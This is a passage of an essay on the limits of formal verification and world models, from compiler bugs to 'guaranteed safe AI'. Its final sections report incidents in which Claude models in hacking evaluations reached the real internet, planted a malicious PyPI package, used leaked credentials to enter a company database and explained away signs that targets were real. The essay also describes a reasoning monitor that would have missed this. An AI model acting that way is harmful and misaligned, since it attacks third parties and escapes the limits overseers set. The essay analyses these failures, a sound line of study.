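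The connecting code, specifications and supporting scripts usually amounted to a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the software that the proofs assumed to be correct. This is good evidence that a proof shows where the remaining risk lies. Fonseca and colleagues therefore built a test kit that concentrates on those parts, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting code.

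The study covers only three prototypes, and the researchers concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs in other trusted parts such as the operating system.

Fonseca and colleagues found the gap in IronFleet's specification by disabling the code that ignores repeated requests, which meant changing only seven lines, and running the verification again. It still passed, so the specification had never required that behaviour. (IronFleet's developers said they already knew this, and added a comment to the code.) A designer could test a plan the same way. Suppose the disk agent compares the two files before deleting the original. If we remove the comparison and the proof still succeeds, then the domain model doesn't include truncated copies.

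### Testing a verified compiler

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run, and a faulty one can make a program misbehave even after it has been proved correct. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years testing C compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random programs that have only one correct result under the rules of C. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one version's output differed from the majority, its compiler was probably wrong.

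This method fails if most of the compilers make the same mistake, just as two engineers who model a system separately can both get the same thing wrong. But the researchers never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output.

They reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of them was CompCert, whose developers had proved much of it correct. Its bugs were in different places from the others':

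- Six bugs that produced wrong results were in the front end, which CompCert's developers hadn't verified.
- Two came from a gap in the model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but the model set no limit, so CompCert sometimes generated a number that didn't fit.
- A handful of others made the compiler crash.

The researchers found no errors in CompCert's middle stages, which optimise the program, but they found errors in those stages of every other compiler they tested. After CompCert's main developer extended the proofs to more of the front end, the researchers spent six years of computer time testing the version then under development and found no wrong results.

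The PowerPC instruction works only if the number fits, so the bug is a missing precondition, like the lock on the disk agent's file. It did little damage because the assembler, the program that handles CompCert's output, rejected the oversized numbers, as the developers had counted on it to do. A planner's output doesn't usually pass through another program that checks it for mistakes.

Regehr, who worked on the Csmith study, says that confidence in CompCert still depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and the processor are right. Tests can find errors in those descriptions, but they can't replace the proof. Paulson explains why by comparing computers to cars. After an hour's test drive, a driver can predict fairly well how a car will handle a dirt road, but a computer is more like a car that drives well and then explodes if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. Verification can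 rule out such failures for the properties it covers, even if no one anticipated them.

The team behind seL4, a fully verified operating-system kernel, uses both proof and testing. Paulson reports that they still test the code the proof assumes is correct, configurations the proof doesn't cover, speed, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test verified code to check whether the specification describes what they wanted.

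### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

The proof technique used on the Remote Agent worked but didn't go far enough. Before the flight, NASA researchers modelled one module of the software that carried out the agent's plans and searched the model with Spin. They found five concurrency errors, which cause failures only when tasks running at the same time interleave in certain orders. Testing is bad at finding these errors because the same test can pass many times before one of those orders occurs.

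A different module deadlocked in flight in 1999 because of an error much like one of those five. A task would check whether an event had occurred and, if it hadn't, go to sleep until it did. If the event occurred after the check but before the task fell asleep, the task never woke up. The disk agent has the same weakness, because a colleague could edit the file between the last check and the deletion.

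Both sides of the 1980s debate could use this case. The method had already found this kind of error, so it might well have prevented the deadlock if someone had applied it to the other module. But the result for the first module was no evidence about the second. I think the case favors the defenders more, because the gap was in coverage. Everyone knew the second module existed and could have checked it, whereas nobody at Thule had a list that included the moon.

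### Guaranteed safe AI

Some AI researchers want to apply this approach to AI systems far more capable than a compiler. Dalrymple and colleagues set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe system needs three components:

- A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. It may produce a proof, or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

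The proposal deals with model error mainly by requiring that the world model cover every potential future effect relevant to the specification. Where feasible, the model should also overapproximate these effects, which means allowing for more than can really happen. It doesn't have to be complete, and how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people will use the system.

Overapproximation is a sound idea, because listing outcomes that never occur doesn't break a strong plan. But the designer must still work out which effects are relevant. Even if the designers of the radar at Thule had been told to include everything relevant, they would still have had to think of the moon. A designer who allows for too many outcomes may also be left with no plan that the verifier can approve, as with the disk.

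Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the AI threats people worry about most are too complex to model precisely, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions completely. A defender can reply that a cautious model requires neither precision nor complete measurements. If the specification is that a crane never hits anyone, the model can assume that people may be anywhere outside a fence and move in any way. The designer then needs to know only that the fence holds.

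This reply is convincing for the crane, but much less so for an agent that negotiates with people or writes its own programs. Smith, borrowing a term from Terry Winograd, says that modelling works best in "systematic domains", where the relevant objects and relationships are well defined in advance. He gives warehouse inventories as an example, and conflict negotiations as a counterexample. A fence turns the area around a crane into something like a systematic domain, but there is no obvious equivalent for a conversation.

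Two systems from 2026 have the same three components and work on narrow tasks. In SOTERIA, the tool contracts are the world model, the policy rules are the specification, and an automated prover is the verifier. The monitor built by Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculates the kind of probability bound that the definition allows. Better provers would help such systems verify longer plans, but would not help them check the tool descriptions.

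### When the fence has a hole

Engineers can try to make a world model true by controlling the surroundings, for example by running an AI system on a computer with no internet connection. The guarantee then depends on that isolation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which the assumed isolation did not exist. The incidents show what can happen when an agent acts on a false description of its environment, though none involved a formal proof.

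All four happened during tests of how well Anthropic's Claude models could break into computers. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave the models access anyway, and they broke into real systems.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to plant a malicious package in PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It spent hours trying to register an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside computers installed the package. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

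The model had plenty of evidence that this was the real internet. Anthropic showed each result from the run, without context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly identified the system as real for only about 1% of its actions. When security scanners installed the package, the model described the scanners as part of a realistic simulation.

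Another model ran tests to check whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was on a full replica. That hypothesis is a bit like the disk model that lists all sixteen states as outcomes of every action, because hardly any observation counts against either. Almost anything the agent could observe on the real internet, it could also observe on a perfect copy. The agent eventually realised its mistake and stopped, but in most replays from that point it carried on.

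Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the exercise. The September assessment withdraws that explanation as too generous. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as without the added evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

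Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the test network. A perfect description of the network wouldn't have fixed this, because the instructions lacked a rule about which systems were off limits.

Execution monitoring assumes that an agent will recognise a mismatch when it observes one. Mythos 5 observed many mismatches but explained them away. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the incident because the same reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably when Anthropic tested them.

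Someone other than the agent also needs to test the isolation. A quick connection test before the run might not have been enough here, because Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found during the task. The testers would have had to look for ways out as persistently as the model did.
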